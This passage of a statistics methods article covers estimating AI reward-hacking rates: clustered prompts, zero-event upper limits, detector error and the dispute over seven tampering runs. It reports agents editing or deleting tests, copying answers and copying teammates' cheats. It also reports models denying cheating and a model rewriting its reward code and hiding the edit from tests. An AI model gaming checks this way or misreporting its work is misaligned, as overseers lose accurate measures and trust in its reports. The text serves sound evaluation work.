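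With 50 runs per prompt and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. The 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 64 independent ones, and the Wilson upper limit for zero hacks rises from 0.4% to 5.7%. More repeats would hardly help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that the effective number of repeated ratings of one item cannot exceed 1/ρ. Twenty prompts with a ρ of 0.3 are therefore equivalent to at most 67 independent runs, however many times the evaluator runs each one.

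For rare hacks, ρ has a simple meaning. If one run of a randomly chosen prompt contains a hack, the probability that another run of the same prompt also contains one is

$$\bar p + \rho\,(1-\bar p)$$

When the average rate is low, the probability that a prompt that has produced one hack will produce another on a given run is close to ρ, so a ρ of 0.3 means a probability of about 30%. If hacks are rare and about equally likely on every prompt, ρ is close to zero and the binomial formula is nearly right. If a few prompts cause nearly all the hacks, ρ can be large even when the average rate is tiny.

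### How strong the correlation is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors into the evaluation of language models from the social sciences, where they were already common. If prompt i produces $k_i$ hacks in m runs, and n is the total number of runs, the formula reduces to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i (k_i - m\hat p)^2}$$

The clustered standard error requires no estimate of ρ, because the correlation already affects how far each prompt's count is from the average. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which translates each of 250 maths problems into ten languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. MGSM resembles a prompt sweep with ten wordings per task, and the ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28.

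To estimate ρ directly, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a one-way analysis of variance. For a sweep with equal numbers of runs, this compares MSB, which is m times the variance of the observed prompt rates, with MSW, the variance among runs of the same prompt:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (m-1)\,\text{MSW}}$$

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* also warns against pooling results from different tasks, because differences between the tasks then inflate the estimate. To measure how much wording matters, an evaluator should calculate ρ among the wordings of each task and use a separate ρ for differences between tasks.

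The OWE-Bench entry in the table is calculated from the published counts. It is a range because those counts don't show whether four of Argon's attempts came from one task or two. The HCAST value is rougher because it assumes the same hacking rate in the two task groups where o3 hacked.

| Data | Cluster | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, accuracy | Maths problem | about 0.28 |
| GAIA, accuracy of tool-using agents | Question | 0.30–0.77 |
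| FRAMES, accuracy on multi-document questions | Question | 0.50–0.71 |
| HCAST, hacks by o3 | Task group | about 0.3 |
| OWE-Bench, exploit attempts by Gemini 4 Argon | Task | 0.59–0.69 |

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) report the GAIA and FRAMES figures in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They ran most models 64 times per question. The lowest value, 0.30, was for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest questions, where it answered 6.6% correctly.

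Because the 208 runs are correlated, they provide only as much information as 35 to 41 independent runs. This widens the Wilson interval around Argon's 5.3% rate from 3.0–9.2% to roughly 1.5–17%.

### More prompts or more repeats

For a fixed number of runs, the within-prompt term of the variance stays the same however the evaluator divides the runs among prompts. The between-prompt term shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so the best way to estimate the average is to run as many different prompts as possible, once each. The table shows five ways to divide 1,000 runs, with the Wilson upper limit if all the runs are clean.

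| Prompts × runs | Effective runs, ρ = 0.05 | Upper limit | Effective runs, ρ = 0.3 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.4% | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 200 × 5 | 833 | 0.5% | 455 | 0.8% |
| 100 × 10 | 690 | 0.6% | 270 | 1.4% |
| 20 × 50 | 290 | 1.3% | 64 | 5.7% |
| 5 × 200 | 91 | 4.0% | 16 | 19% |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect on GSM-Symbolic, a maths test that generates problems from templates. The standard deviation of a 100-problem score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, with ten from each.

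Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance formula above and recommend more questions over more repeats. They calculate that with 400 runs and a between-question variance five times the within-question variance, 100 questions run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions run 40 times each. But their first confidence interval formula divides by the total number of runs, as if all runs were independent. For the ten-question design, that formula would make the standard error almost six times too small.

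Repeats do have their uses. If writing and checking a new prompt costs as much as c runs, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to run each prompt about

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

times. If a prompt costs as much as ten runs, this gives about five runs per prompt when ρ is 0.3, and 31 when ρ is 0.01. Some repeats are also necessary to estimate ρ at all, since one run per prompt can't separate the two kinds of variance.

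New prompts help only if they differ in ways that affect hacking. If hacking depends mainly on the task, 20 paraphrases of one task add little more information than repeated runs of a single prompt would.

Sometimes the evaluator has no more prompts to draw, or cares only about the ones in hand. If the set contains M prompts and the evaluator has drawn J of them, the between-prompt term is multiplied by about 1 − J/M. Once the evaluator has used every prompt, the term vanishes and only repeats can improve the estimate. Qiu found that leaving out this correction produced errors of 13–21% in the predicted standard deviations for GSM-Symbolic, and 25–35% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks from a small number of code repositories. The correction also means that the 0.4% limit from 1,000 clean runs is valid for the average rate over those 20 prompts, but not for other prompts.

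An evaluator who wants each prompt's own rate needs many repeats too. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of failure rates stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once they do. This is poor advice for rare hacks, because a prompt with a 1% hack rate has a 61% chance of producing 50 clean runs, in which case the estimate stays at zero and looks stable.

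### When every run is clean

Clustering is hardest to handle when there are no hacks. Every term in Miller's formula is then zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too. The formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. The clustered bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts, produces only zeros. The data contain no information about whether hacks would be scattered across prompts or concentrated in a few.

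*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, ran each prompt 20 times and found an overall within-prompt correlation of 0.258. This gives a design effect of 5.9, so its 2,400 runs provided about as much information as 407 independent runs. In one group of 600 runs the event never occurred, and two standard regression methods for correlated data failed. The study instead reported the exact upper limit and the rule of three, both of which assume independent runs. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% for 600 runs, but the limit would be about 3% if the overall design effect applied to this group.

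The simplest remedy is to treat each prompt as one observation. Twenty clean prompts become 0 out of 20, with a Wilson upper limit of 16%. The other 980 runs no longer count as separate observations, but the exact limit for 0 out of 20, which is 16.8%, holds for any value of ρ and any pattern of rates, as long as the evaluator drew the prompts at random. The chance that a randomly drawn prompt comes out clean is at most $1-\bar p$ however many runs it gets, so the chance that all J do is at most $(1-\bar p)^J$.

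Another remedy is to take ρ from a pilot study or from earlier models. Qiu tested this for accuracy scores. On GSM-Symbolic, pilot data on 15 questions predicted that the standard deviation of the ten-template design would be 3.49 times that of the 100-template design, and the measured ratio on other questions was 3.52. These are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data, and individual predictions were off by up to 16%. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten randomly chosen submissions predicted the typical ratio for 119 others to within 3%.

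Borrowing ρ from an earlier model is riskier for reward hacking than for accuracy. Accuracy data contain plenty of right and wrong answers, whereas an estimate of ρ for hacks may depend on one or two prompts that produced them, and a new model may hack in a different pattern from the old one. Because ρ is linked to repetition, the evaluator can check it with few runs by collecting prompts on which similar models have hacked and rerunning those models several times on each. The share of reruns with a hack is roughly the ρ to borrow.

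With zero events, the upper limit depends on how hack rates are distributed across prompts, as well as on ρ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula as a first-order heuristic, because the design effect corrects only the variance. Suppose the model hacks about a third of the time on 17% of prompts and never on the rest. Then ρ is 0.3, the average rate is 5.7%, and 20 prompts with 50 runs each have a 2.5% chance of showing no hacks. This agrees with the upper limit from the design effect. But if the prompts' rates follow a beta distribution with the same ρ, many prompts have small rates that 50 runs would probably reveal. The upper limit, the average rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing no hacks, is then only 2.4%.

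A third approach models the prompts' rates explicitly. Bowyer and colleagues assume that each prompt's rate comes from a beta distribution with mean θ and a concentration d, so that

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\bigr), \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{d+1}$$

The number of hacks on each prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution. They put a uniform prior on θ and an exponential prior with mean 1 on d. To fit the model, they draw many pairs of θ and d from the priors, weight each pair by the probability it gives the observed counts, and take the interval from the weighted values of θ.

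They tested this method against others on simulated clustered data. Only the clustered Bayesian interval achieved the stated coverage at every sample size. The ordinary and clustered normal-approximation intervals, the bootstrap, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson all failed to achieve it. But the test favoured the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same priors it assumes. The result shows that modelling the clusters can work, but an evaluator whose prompts don't fit those priors can't count on the same coverage.

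When no run contains a hack, the upper limit depends mostly on the priors. An exponential prior on d with mean 1 gives a 90% probability that ρ exceeds 0.3, which is a strong assumption about how concentrated hacks are. For 20 prompts with 50 clean runs each, this prior gives an upper limit of about 10%. Raising the prior mean of d to 10, which favours weaker clustering, lowers the limit to about 7%.

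| Treatment of 20 × 50 clean runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent runs | 0.4% |
| Design effect with ρ = 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Beta-binomial with ρ fixed at 0.3 | 2.4% |
| Design effect with ρ = 0.3 | 5.7% |
| Beta-binomial, prior mean of d = 10 | about 7% |
| Beta-binomial, Bowyer and colleagues' priors | about 10% |
| One observation per prompt | 16% |

These limits differ by a factor of 40, and the data can't show which one is right. It is probably most defensible to report both the last one, which needs no assumption about ρ, and a design-effect limit, along with the ρ it uses and the source of that value. An evaluator who finds 16% too high to be useful should run more prompts. With 100 clean prompts, the same method gives 3.7%, even if each prompt is run only once.

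### The sample size of the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Thaman gives an exact upper limit of 1.3% for the two Claude models that never hacked the standard tasks, which implies roughly 280 independent observations. But each model attempted only 40 task instances (ten from each of four families) and 35 chains of linked tasks.

Thaman seems to count every separately scored step as an observation. Each family has six steps, so if each instance included all six, there would be 240 steps. Adding the 35 chains gives 275 observations and an upper limit of 1.33%. The published interval for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 10.0% to 18.5%, also fits a sample of about 275. Some other figures don't fit, such as DeepSeek-V3's hack rate of 0.4% on one family. With about 70 observations per family, a single hack would give a rate of 1.4%.

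Treating the steps as independent is optimistic, though not absurd. In this part of the benchmark the model attempts each step as a separate task, with no memory of having hacked an earlier one. But the steps of a family share a subject, a style of data and probably some of the same loopholes. If ρ among the six steps of an instance were 0.3, the 240 steps would be equivalent to 96 independent ones, and adding the chains would give 131 observations and an upper limit of 2.8%. If only the 40 instances were independent, the limit would be 8.8%. Both limits are above Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 1.8% on the hard tasks, so under either assumption that rate is compatible with its clean record on the standard tasks, although it had seemed too high.

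Thaman more cautiously counts each chain as one observation. This is the right choice because the steps of a chain share a random seed and each step uses the output of the one before. For a claim about other kinds of work, though, even 40 overstates the number of independent observations, because the benchmark samples only four kinds of task. Zero out of four has an exact upper limit of 60%.

### Hacks that spread

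Besides sharing a prompt or task, runs can be correlated because one directly influences another. In the ten-game Wordle sequences from Roth and colleagues, a model that hacked once almost always hacked again. Each of the three models played 20 sequences, giving 200 games per model but only 20 independent starts. Roth and colleagues sensibly score each sequence as one run.

Scoring each game separately would make the results look too precise. Suppose a model discovers the exploit in the sixth game of half its sequences and uses it from then on. It hacks in 50 of 200 games, and the Wilson interval, which treats the games as independent, is 19% to 31%. Treating each of the 20 sequences as one observation widens the interval to about 13% to 37%. The average hacking rate would also change with the length of the sequences, since the model has more time to find the exploit in longer ones and more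 games in which to repeat it.

Hacking can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test. Agents in a team could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Of the agents who saw a cheat there that the automatic check had accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs with an accepted cheat in view.

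Vaid also tested whether the effect carries over to a new problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat continued in the same conversation to a new problem, this time with an empty record. Of these, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting each run in a new context, without files from earlier runs, should therefore remove much of this dependence.

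In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. One group of 764 agents came from only four networks, and since cheating spreads within a network, the group's effective sample size could be much closer to four than to 764. Vaid acknowledges that the experiment had little power to compare types of network.

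The choice of problem mattered even more. On the first problem, cheating reached 30% after three rounds in networks where no honest agent gave a warning. On the second, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Treating those 3,055 agents as independent runs would give an upper limit of 0.1%, which would badly underestimate cheating on the first problem.

Most of Vaid's other experiments used 14 problems with six agents each, for 84 agents per condition. The charts show Wilson intervals, which ignore the shared problems, but the main tests compare agents within each problem, and the pooled analysis gives each problem its own baseline. A contrast as large as 94% against 4% would remain clear after any reasonable correction for the shared problems. The correction matters more for Claude's clean record, whose upper limit is 4.4% if the 84 runs are independent and 22% if each of the 14 problems counts once.

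Evaluators may not know that agents in different runs are communicating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that found a message board during an evaluation and used exploits that other agents had suggested there. It is unclear how much the board increased the cheating, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. But once runs can exchange messages, the evaluator can't treat them as independent observations, and the safest unit of analysis is the whole group that shared the channel.

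### What to report from a sweep

An average rate doesn't show how the hacks are distributed across prompts. The table shows two invented sweeps, each with 20 prompts, 50 runs per prompt and 20 hacks in total. In sweep A the hacks are spread over 13 prompts, much as they would be by chance. In sweep B they all come from one prompt.

| | Sweep A | Sweep B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean hack rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
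| 95% interval for independent runs | 1.3–3.1% | 1.3–3.1% |
| 95% interval with the design effect | 1.3–3.1% | 0.4–10.5% |
| Standard deviation of observed prompt rates | 1.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Highest prompt rate | 6% | 40% |
| Share of prompts with any hack | 65% | 5% |

A report should give the mean with an interval that allows for clustering, and state the number of prompts next to the number of runs. Miller recommends the same for clusters of questions. The spread between prompts matters only where it is larger than chance would produce, and in sweep A chance accounts for the whole 1.9-point spread.

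The highest observed rate overstates the worst prompt's hack rate, because a prompt can rank highest partly by chance. Fresh runs of that prompt, reported separately from the original 50, give an unbiased estimate of its rate. An upper limit on the worst prompt's rate is easier to get. The evaluator can compute a one-sided limit for each prompt and take the largest. This needs no adjustment for the number of prompts, because the claim can be wrong only if the limit for the truly worst prompt is too low. After 50 clean runs on each of 20 prompts, this method gives 95% confidence that none of the 20 has a hack rate above 5.8%.

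The share of prompts with any hack is the only summary for which the ordinary Wilson and exact formulas work unchanged. The sample size is the number of prompts, and the prompts must be independent. Like the share of tasks with a hack, this share should be reported with the number of runs. It can also be far from the mean, because it measures how widespread hacking is rather than how often it occurs. *EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents take prohibited actions when their tools leave out relevant facts, and varied which facts were missing. GPT-6-Luna acted unsafely at least once on 21.0% of tasks, but in only 7.9% of the tested conditions on average.

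The numerator and denominator must also count the same thing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Four out of 328 is 1.2% of prompts, with an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Dividing the four cases by all 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is neither a share of prompts nor a rate per response.

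## Errors in deciding which runs are hacks

All the intervals so far assume that every run is labeled correctly. But the people, programs and language models that check runs for hacks all make mistakes. When hacks are rare, mislabeling a few of the many honest runs as hacks can distort the estimated rate more than sampling error does.

### Flagged rate and true rate

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real hacks that it flags, and specificity is the share of honest runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true hack rate is p, then

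$$\text{flagged rate} = p \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term counts the hacks that the detector catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

Suppose the true hack rate is 1% and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Out of 1,000 runs, ten contain hacks. The detector flags nine of these and about 20 of the 990 honest runs, so the flagged rate is 2.9% and about two-thirds of the flags are false. The 95% Wilson interval for 29 flags in 1,000 runs is 2.0% to 4.1%, which excludes the true rate.

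| True hack rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 17% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 96% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |

When the true hack rate falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the flagged rate barely changes. For this detector, the flagged rate is too high on average when the true rate is below 16.7%, and too low above that, because missed hacks then outnumber false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for this crossover.

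### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this is 0.0088 divided by 0.88, which is 1%. The denominator measures how much better the detector is than chance. If it is zero, the detector flags hacks and honest runs equally often, so its flags give no information about the hack rate. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

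The numerator is the flagged rate minus the detector's false-alarm rate on honest runs. Chance can easily make this difference negative. With 15 flags in 1,000 runs, the estimated hack rate is −0.6%. If the true hack rate is 1% and the evaluator makes only 200 runs, the estimate is negative about 17% of the time, even when the evaluator knows the detector's accuracy exactly.

Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. A reported rate of 0% then means only that the detector raised no more flags than its false alarms would explain. A negative estimate can also be a sign that the detector's accuracy figures are wrong for these runs. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß et al., 2020) suggests that it may be better not to correct the estimate until someone has resolved the conflict between the accuracy figures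 and the observed flags.

### Uncertainty about the detector

Evaluators also have to estimate sensitivity and specificity, using a calibration set of runs whose correct labels they know. If that set is small, one or two results can change the corrected rate substantially, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the prevalence estimate from an HIV survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test. An earlier study of the test had included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. With that study's figures, the corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and −1.0% if two had.

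For a calibration set with $m_1$ hacks and $m_0$ honest runs, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

where f is the flagged rate in n runs, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. The three terms in the numerator are the uncertainty in the flagged rate, in the specificity and in the sensitivity.

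In the example, where the true rate is 1%, using 1,000 runs and a calibration set of 100 hacks and 100 honest runs gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Uncertainty about specificity causes 87% of the variance. Uncertainty about sensitivity causes almost none, because the formula multiplies it by $p^2$, which is 0.0001. A calibration set for rare hacks should therefore consist mostly of honest runs, and the best ratio in this example is about 46 honest runs to one hack. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set, such as ten runs of each kind, and using it to choose the ratio.

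The table compares 95% intervals for the hack rate when the detector flags 29 of 1,000 runs. The second and third rows use Lang and Reiczigel's method, which Lee and colleagues recommend.

| Evidence about the detector | Interval |
|---|---|
| Accuracy known exactly | 0.03–2.4% |
| Tested on 1,000 honest runs and 100 hacks | 0–2.7% |
| Tested on 100 honest runs and 100 hacks | 0–3.9% |

Flor and colleagues tested such intervals on about a million simulated data sets. Intervals that treated the detector's accuracy as known covered the true rate much less than 95% of the time. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one came close to 95%. But they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so the results provide little evidence about rates near 1%.

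A confidence interval should allow for detector error even when the detector makes no errors on a small calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters and redraws the sensitivity and specificity each time. This handles clustering and detector error together well, and evaluators of reward hacking could use it with prompts as the clusters. But if the observed specificity is 100%, every redraw is also 100%, so the interval includes no uncertainty about specificity. The Wald interval has the same problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids it by giving the flagged rate, sensitivity and specificity each a Jeffreys prior, so a calibration set with no missed cases isn't treated as proof of perfect sensitivity.

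### Reading the flagged runs

When hacks are rare, the detector usually flags few runs, and a person can read them all. In the example, reading 29 transcripts would confirm nine hacks in 1,000 runs and give a Wilson interval of 0.5% to 1.7%. This interval is narrower than the one from 1,000 labelled honest runs and takes far less work to get, but it covers only the hacks that the detector can catch.

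The missed hacks still need a limit. Whatever the specificity, the flagged rate is at least p times the sensitivity, so

$$p \le \frac{\text{flagged rate}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

Suppose a detector flags nothing in 1,000 independent runs, and in an earlier test it caught 10 of 12 known hacks. The exact upper limit on the flagged rate is 0.37%, and the exact lower limit on the sensitivity is 52%. Dividing the first limit by the second gives an upper limit of 0.7% on the hack rate. This limit has at least 95% confidence, because each of the limits used to calculate it has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong.

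*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, estimates its judge's sensitivity at about 20%. At that sensitivity, the same clean record would give an upper limit of 1.8%. The paper also points out that a judge's report of zero failures gives no upper limit if nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity.

### An audit of 100 runs

The Reward Hacking Benchmark finds hacks by applying fixed rules to logs of each run's commands, file accesses and outputs. To check the rules, Thaman read 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, in which the model had listed a folder's contents but had not used the information. Thaman found no hacks in the unflagged runs.

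In the first result, 6% of the flags are wrong. Thaman calls this a false-positive rate, but that term normally means the share of honest runs that get flagged. If the rules flagged 6% of honest runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would almost certainly have been flagged at least once on the standard tasks, and neither was. Across all models, the rules flagged 6.5% of runs. If 6% of those flags are wrong, the specificity is about 99.6%, which is very good.

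Low but non-zero rates are less certain. All three false alarms were flagged as "leakage", which means getting answers from files that aren't part of the task. Leakage was also the main kind of hack for DeepSeek-V3, whose rate of 0.6% probably represents only one or two flags. Those could easily be false alarms too.

The 50 clean unflagged runs are only limited evidence that the rules catch most hacks. The exact 95% upper limit for 0 out of 50 is 7.1%, far above the rates that Thaman reports for the best models. If 7.1% of unflagged runs contained hacks, the rules would miss about half of all hacks. A random sample of 50 from 13 models would also include only about four runs per model, so it hardly tests whether the two Claude models' clean records are accurate.

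To put an upper limit of 0.5% on missed hacks, an evaluator would have to review about 740 transcripts and find no missed hacks. Each model has only about 275 scored results, so an evaluator who wants to vouch for one model could read all of its transcripts. The rules can't detect exploits that nobody anticipated, so Thaman treats the published rates as lower bounds.

### Judges, hidden tests and file checks

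In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three kinds of detector on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent could see and edit most of the tests for its program. The first detector was a language-model judge that read the problem and the final program. The second ran hidden tests and flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The third checked for changes to the test files. A person then reviewed everything the detectors flagged.

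The hidden tests flagged honest mistakes as well as hacks. Across the three coding agents that Gabor and colleagues examined in detail, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case, and three were "heuristic" solutions, which use shortcuts that work for many inputs but not all. The hidden tests also missed some hacks, because an agent can copy a few answers into its program and still fail the visible tests. A study that looks for hacks only among programs that pass the visible tests would miss these too.

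Most of the file changes that set off alarms were harmless. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the testing script several times, but only after its program had passed, probably because it had learned in training to clean up. It also edited the script once, and Gabor and colleagues counted this as a hack even though the submitted program was correct.

The judges did best. GPT-5, used as a judge on 308 programs, wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones and missed two of the 12 hacks. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test, where it is debatable what counts as a hack. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 and several other judges missed no hacks.

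But the published percentages imply only four hacks on problems with sound tests, so zero misses still leaves an exact upper limit of 60% on the miss rate. Across all 12 hacks, the interval for GPT-5's sensitivity is 52% to 98%. Even this interval may overstate sensitivity, because Gabor and colleagues only spot-checked the unflagged programs. A hack that every detector missed would usually count as a non-hack. The judges also received only the final program, so they couldn't detect an attempt that the agent had later removed.

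The definition of a hack affects the measured rate even more than the choice of detector does. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, copied test answers into its solutions on 2.1% of the problems with sound tests and wrote heuristic solutions on 20.7%. Gabor and colleagues call the heuristics misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking. Counting them would raise Claude's rate to 22.8%.

### Detectors on new kinds of transcript

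An evaluator who applies the correction assumes that the detector is as accurate on the new runs as it was on the calibration set. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy varies by source. They combined eleven public data sets and ran six inexpensive language models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of the sources. One source was MALT, a set of agent transcripts with human-reviewed labels. METR (2025) built MALT because it had started using language models to monitor its evaluations and had no reliable labels to check them against.

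The false-alarm rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini's overall accuracy was 93.4%, but on a set where about half of the examples were hacks. Its published figures imply a sensitivity of about 89%, so it is close to the detector in the worked example. If 1% of runs were hacks, about 70% of Gemini's flags would be false, as would about 98% of GPT-5 Nano's.

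The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two sources with long transcripts of tool use, than on the other sources. Most of the loss was in sensitivity, which fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these two sources also differ from the others in length, format, type of hack and quality of labels, so tool use may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a sensitivity measured on short coding examples may be far too high for long agent runs.

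In the worked example, suppose the sensitivity is 65% rather than the assumed 90%. The correction would then give a hack rate of 0.7% on average instead of 1%. If instead the specificity is 97% rather than the assumed 98%, the correction would give 2.1% on average. An error of one point in specificity therefore changes the estimate more than an error of 25 points in sensitivity.

Small changes to the setup can also affect accuracy. When Quan and colleagues removed the model's reasoning from the transcripts, one judge got better at separating hacks from honest runs, one got worse, and a third stayed the same. Evaluators should therefore validate the exact combination of judge, instructions, transcript format and threshold they plan to use.

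### Planted exploits

Roth and colleagues avoid most of this uncertainty by planting the exploits themselves. In Hack-Verifiable TextArena, software applies a fixed rule to flag any use of a planted exploit, so nobody has to interpret a transcript and the same run always gets the same verdict.

These rates, however, cover only the planted exploits. If a model finds a different loophole, the software won't detect it, so the method works best in simple environments with no other bugs. The rule also doesn't establish why a model took an action. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity, much like the folder listings that Thaman counted as false alarms. They argue that most of the hacks are deliberate, because models sometimes acknowledge the rules in their reasoning before breaking them, and usually repeat a hack once they have found it. This argument is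 convincing for models that hack repeatedly, but less so for one that opened a file once.

### Asking the model

Asking the model whether it cheated takes less work. AISI tried this after its cyber evaluations and found that models did not reliably admit to cheating attempts that its monitor had detected. The models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often said the action had been allowed. AISI notes that the models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules in some of these cases.

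The models' reasoning was also an unreliable guide. Many models cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. Thaman's figures are somewhat better, with an explicit rationale in 72% of hacks by models whose reasoning was visible, but a monitor that relied on such statements would still miss the other 28%. Both methods may help explain a hack that someone has already found, but neither is sensitive enough to support a claim that hacking is rare.

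AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate by testing it on cheating that people had already found. Cheating that people overlook may be harder for a monitor to detect, so the true miss rate could be higher. AISI describes its rates as lower bounds, but this holds only if the monitor's misses outnumber its false alarms. AISI does not report the monitor's specificity. If it were 98%, there would be about nine false alarms per model, or about a quarter of the 37 flags for Claude Mythos Preview.

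### Seven disputed events

People who have read every flagged transcript may still disagree about what to count as a hack. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained Claude 2 models on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to exploit the scoring. In the final test, they asked a model how many training steps had taken place and gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 runs, and in seven of those it also edited the testing code so that the change would go unnoticed.

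Critics objected that some of the seven cases were harmless. The original code gave a reward of −10 whatever the model did, which looks like a bug that a helpful assistant might reasonably fix. In one transcript, the model raised its reward and then decided to return to the original task, so it doesn't seem to have been intent on scheming. One critic judged that only a quarter to a half of the cases were malign.

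The researchers replied that the task was only to report a number, so rewriting the reward code was not benign, whatever reason the model gave. They had cut a longer discussion of the models' reasoning from the paper because seven examples were too few to support general claims. They also agreed that the low rate was fairly good news about the models of the time, given how strongly the training had encouraged this behaviour.

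The table shows how the exact 95% interval changes if fewer events count.

| Events counted | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21.4 | 8.6–44.0 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 3.3–31.3 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 0.7–22.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0–11.3 |

Reducing the count from seven to two halves the upper limit but divides the lower limit by about twelve. The dispute therefore matters little for showing that this kind of tampering is rare, since the upper limit is below one in 2,000 in every row, but much more for showing that it happens at some minimum rate. The choice of which behaviour to count has a larger effect than the dispute over the seven runs. Counting all 45 runs in which the model rewrote its reward gives a rate of 137 per 100,000, with an interval of 100 to 184.

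Some commentators thought the exact count didn't matter, because if a developer trained a model in an environment where successful tampering earned a high reward, even very rare successes would become more common. One of them suggested that the important question was whether the rate exceeded roughly one in a million. Even with only two events, the lower confidence limit is above that, at about seven in a million. Others replied that nobody knows where such a threshold lies, so a higher rate should still cause more concern than a lower one.

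The researchers have the better case for counting all seven events as tampering, because a count based on actions doesn't depend on explanations that may be unreliable. The critics are right, though, that the constant −10 makes the motive hard to judge, and seven events are weak evidence that the models were pursuing reward for its own sake. An evaluator can limit these disputes by writing down what counts as a hack before reading any transcripts, and by publishing both a strict count and a broad one, each with its own confidence interval.

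## Estimating rates too low for ordinary sampling

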